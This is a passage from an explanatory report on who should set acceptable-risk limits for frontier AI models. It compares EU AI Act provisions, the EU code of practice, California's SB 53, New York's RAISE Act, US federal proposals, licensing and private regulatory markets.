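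A public authority can also bind every company at once. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, warns that a company with a fixed limit could fall behind less careful rivals. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that developers may be unable to keep such limits without industry-wide or international standards. That is a reason to doubt voluntary limits and to support a legal limit that applies to everyone.

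### Starr's view and the charge against AI developers

Chauncey Starr's view that technologists should only estimate risks was also a view about democracy. He wanted elected representatives and regulators to make the decision, taking account of how the public sees the danger as well as what the experts calculate. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, he regarded experts who made the decision themselves as a sign of an autocratic society. (Starr did recommend a limit for nuclear power, but a recommendation leaves the decision to others.)

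Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, accuse AI developers of ignoring this division of labour. They argue that companies and organisations focused on "AI safety" have taken over decisions about acceptable risk and justified looser standards by pointing to an arms race with China. They call part of this "safety revisionism", meaning that developers borrow terms such as "safety case" from engineering but drop their strict requirements. In engineering, a safety case shows that a system meets a limit that society has already accepted, so it proves much less if the developer also chooses the limit.

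The charge is most convincing for military systems and critical infrastructure, the main subject of Khlaaf and Myers West's paper. Those fields have established safety standards, and a developer that wants to sell a language model for use in them should have to meet those standards. The charge is less convincing for general-purpose models, because society never agreed on a risk limit for them. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that governments have yet to settle on one, so developers were filling a gap more than replacing an existing rule.

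They may also overstate how democratically older industries set limits, which they describe as the result of broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. The US nuclear regulator did consult the public on its safety goals, but aviation's limit comes from a technical document that few passengers have heard of. Those industries did have a public body that answered to elected politicians and did not profit from a lax limit. AI could have such a body without a national debate about every limit.

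### What the public would accept

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, agrees that they should not set the acceptable level of risk alone. It wrote that deciding on acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit "requires inclusive public discourse" and suitable governance structures. It did not say who should finally decide, or what developers should do while the discussion continues.

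In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. About 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only about 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. This suggests that many Americans would put the burden of proof on developers, as an acceptable-risk rule does.

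But the survey didn't establish an acceptable level of risk. "Proven safe" could mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster to one person and no chance at all to another. Respondents also didn't have to say how much they would give up for safety, for example by waiting ten more years for a medical treatment.

Asking people directly what level of risk is acceptable might not help much. *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection* (Hammitt and Graham, 1999) reviewed surveys about small health risks and found that people's answers often changed far too little when the size of the risk changed. Someone who would pay nearly the same to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk as a 1-in-100,000 risk can't tell a regulator which is acceptable. A smaller group that spends several days with experts and worked examples might give more useful answers, though it would represent the public less directly.

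*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which AI experts rated limits on intolerable risk among the best ways to reduce large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. Some of the experts commented that the limits might work only if legitimate third parties set them. This is useful policy advice, but experts can't consent to a risk on behalf of everyone else.

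### Objections to leaving the limit to regulators

One objection is that regulators know too little about AI. In 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on AI safety warned that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest models, needed many more staff. In a statement published with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they supported expanding the office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the EU's AI law to 200. They also complained that nobody at the office was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI.

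This is a serious problem for checking a developer's risk estimate, but a weaker reason to let the developer choose the limit. A parliament can decide that a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths is too high without knowing how to train a model, but it needs experts to tell it whether a particular model carries that risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators may even have to produce their own risk estimates.

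Another objection is that fixed limits become outdated. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The drafters expected their rules to apply to 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass this threshold within a few years.

A limit written into a statute can be especially hard to change. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Chemists later learned to detect tiny traces of such substances, so the rule applied to many harmless amounts. Congress did not exempt pesticide residues from it until 1996.

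Limits on harm should last longer than limits on computing power or test scores. A 1-in-10-million chance of 100,000 deaths will mean the same thing in ten years, whatever technology causes it. The tests that show whether a model meets the limit will need frequent revision, and a legislature can leave them to an agency.

Regulators can also be too cautious, because the public blames them for a disaster they allowed but seldom for a benefit they delayed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the stricter drug rules the United States adopted in 1962 had harmed patients more by keeping useful medicines off the market than they had helped them by keeping out ineffective ones. His estimates are disputed.

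The opposite danger is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in a new flight-control system. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Aviation's strict risk limit applied throughout, but the regulator relied too heavily on the manufacturer to show that the aircraft met it. An AI regulator with few technical staff could easily make the same mistake.

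### "Acceptable" risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in areas such as hiring and medicine, and another for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A frontier model comes under the second set, but a product built on it can also come under the first.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This is close to the method safety engineers use, but the article sets no numerical thresholds and doesn't specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable. In practice, the provider judges first and the authorities may check the judgement later.

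Article 9 does not mention benefits. It requires providers to design risks out "in as far as technically feasible". Read literally, this is stricter than ALARP, because a safeguard can be feasible and still cost far more than it is worth. The Commission's original proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Costs can still be considered under the principle of proportionality, which prohibits legal burdens that are excessive for their purpose. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* identifies precaution and proportionality as the two principles behind these controls, and they can conflict when a safeguard is expensive.

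The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, it excludes any danger that nobody knows how to reduce, however severe, although refusing release makes most sense for that kind of danger.

None of these duties applied in December 2026. The EU had postponed them that July to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

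### The EU's duties for the largest models

Developers of models with systemic risk have had legal duties since August 2025. The main one, given in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The article doesn't specify how far developers must reduce these risks, either through a cost-benefit test or a limit.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". It may first hold talks with the provider, and can make any commitments the provider offers in them binding. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

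The Commission has had these powers since August 2026. Providers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so its power to withdraw one works best against dangers that are noticed while there is still time to act.

### The code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show that they are meeting these duties. Most leading developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

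The safety chapter is the nearest thing in current AI governance to an acceptable-risk rule for frontier models. A developer that signs it agrees to follow these steps:

1. Define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
2. Explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
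3. Compare the model with the tiers and leave a safety margin.
4. Proceed "only" if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or recall the model, and then assess the risks again.

The last step covers developing and using a model as well as selling it, so the code can apply to a model that stays inside the company.

The developer sets its own acceptable level of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that the developer must do this in advance, so that it can't adjust its tolerance just before a release. The developer has to confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. This timetable weakens the protection, because two weeks before launch the developer knows a great deal about its model and has strong commercial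 reasons to release it. The developer may also revise its framework later, as long as it records what it changed and why.

The code doesn't exclude benefits, so they can influence a developer's choice of tiers. Once the developer has set its criteria, the code has no exception for an especially useful model. This matches the distinction Koessler and colleagues draw between setting a limit and applying it. But a developer could write criteria loose enough to accept the example release, and no figure in the code would rule this out.

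The main check is a report to the AI Office, in which the developer must justify in detail why it accepts the risks, describe its safety margins, and list the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The list is valuable because it commits the developer to saying in advance what would change its mind. The office normally receives the report by the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if it has an interim version and believes the developer is acting in good faith. Receiving the report that late gives the office little chance to influence the release.

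### California and New York

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first American law on frontier AI safety. According to the bill's official digest, reproduced by CalMatters, a large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. It must also send the state summaries of some of its catastrophic risk assessments.

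The act covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack in the example release would easily meet that threshold. But the developer decides how to assess the risk, whether to weigh benefits against it, and whether to accept it. The act gives the state no power to forbid the release. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

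The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. A developer is probably less likely to break a promise to "appropriately manage" the risk of a catastrophe than a promise to keep its chance below 1 in 10 million. The penalty is small, though, at most 0.02% of the example developer's profit per violation.

Stricter versions of this law failed. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable critical harm. The New York legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, but the final version dropped it and instead requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, as California does. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*,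 2026).

Both bans would have left room for cost-benefit analysis, because in American law whether a risk is unreasonable usually depends partly on what people would have to give up to avoid it. A developer could have defended the example release by arguing that its benefits far exceeded its expected harm. The states were therefore considering a power to stop releases without a fixed limit on risk.

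| Rule | Who chooses the limit? | May benefits count? | Can it stop a release? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider at first, with later checks | The text is silent | Yes, authorities can order a withdrawal | Not yet applied |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The text sets no limit | The text is silent | Yes, the Commission can seek a restriction or recall | In force |
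| EU code of practice | The developer | When setting the criteria | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | If the developer wishes | No | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The developer | If the developer wishes | No | Begins in January 2027 |

### Federal bills and the White House accord

The United States has no federal law that limits the risk of a frontier model. One of the stricter proposals is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment and fine those that did not at least $1 million a day. Testing would give the government its own evidence, but officials would still need a standard for judging it.

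On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could still help, because a company finds it harder to ignore its own rules when someone else is checking. But if the company sets its own risk limit, the auditor can confirm only that the company stayed within it, not that the limit protects the public.

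### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer could not release a model until a public agency approved it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested such an agency for the most capable models when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Newman and colleagues point to food and medicines, where governments do not let manufacturers decide on their own whether their products are safe.

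Licensing determines who decides, but not which method they use. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a medicine if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients who take it. An AI agency that used this test would probably approve the example release, while one that applied the Dutch nuclear limit could refuse it.

The main cost of a review is delay. If the benefits missed during a review are never recovered, a six-month review would cost $12.5 billion for each model like the one in the example. Suppose the review always detects and stops models with a hidden 1-in-10 chance of the attack, each of which would have caused an expected net loss of $105 billion. The review is then worthwhile only if more than about one model in nine has such a flaw. For a one-month review, the threshold falls to about one in 50. A licensing agency therefore needs enough expert staff to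 work quickly, and it could limit full reviews to models whose early test results look dangerous.

Licensing may also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford the paperwork more easily than new firms can. This matters less if the licence applies only to models that are already very expensive to build.

### Independent verification

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set the results the regulators had to achieve, and elected officials would still decide how much risk was acceptable. The regulators would compete to develop better tests and could pay staff more than a government agency could, which would help with the shortage of expertise.

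Developers might hire the most lenient private regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess their investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The government would have to check the regulators' work and withdraw licences from lax ones. It could also assign a regulator to each developer, though this would reduce the benefits of competition.

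California considered a weaker version in 2025. Under SB 813, a developer could have volunteered for certification by an approved private body and received some protection in lawsuits over harm. That would have rewarded developers for accepting outside checks, but a certificate based on a loose standard could have left victims with less protection than before.

### A risk limit in law

A legislature could also write a limit on risk into law, or order a regulator to set one. The US Clean Air Act uses a risk threshold to trigger a review rather than an automatic ban. The Environmental Protection Agency must consider stricter rules for a type of factory if, after installing the required controls, it still exposes the person most at risk to a lifetime chance of cancer above 1 in a million. The agency treats about 1 in 10,000 as the highest risk it would normally accept. Between the two figures,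 it can consider costs.

A similar law for AI could set one level of risk that triggers a review and a higher one that normally prevents release. This would suit the warning system that Koessler and colleagues propose, which could also let the regulator veto a release. If the trigger were below 1 in 10,000, officials would have to review the example release and explain publicly why they allowed or refused it.

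Legislators would struggle to agree on the figures, as the millionfold difference between the British and Dutch limits suggests. A legal limit would also do little good if developers alone produced the risk estimates, so it needs independent verification. It also needs an agency that can stop a release. A country could introduce verification first, because tests and incident reports would help it choose a sensible limit. However, companies might then go on choosing the limit for years while public institutions gathered evidence.
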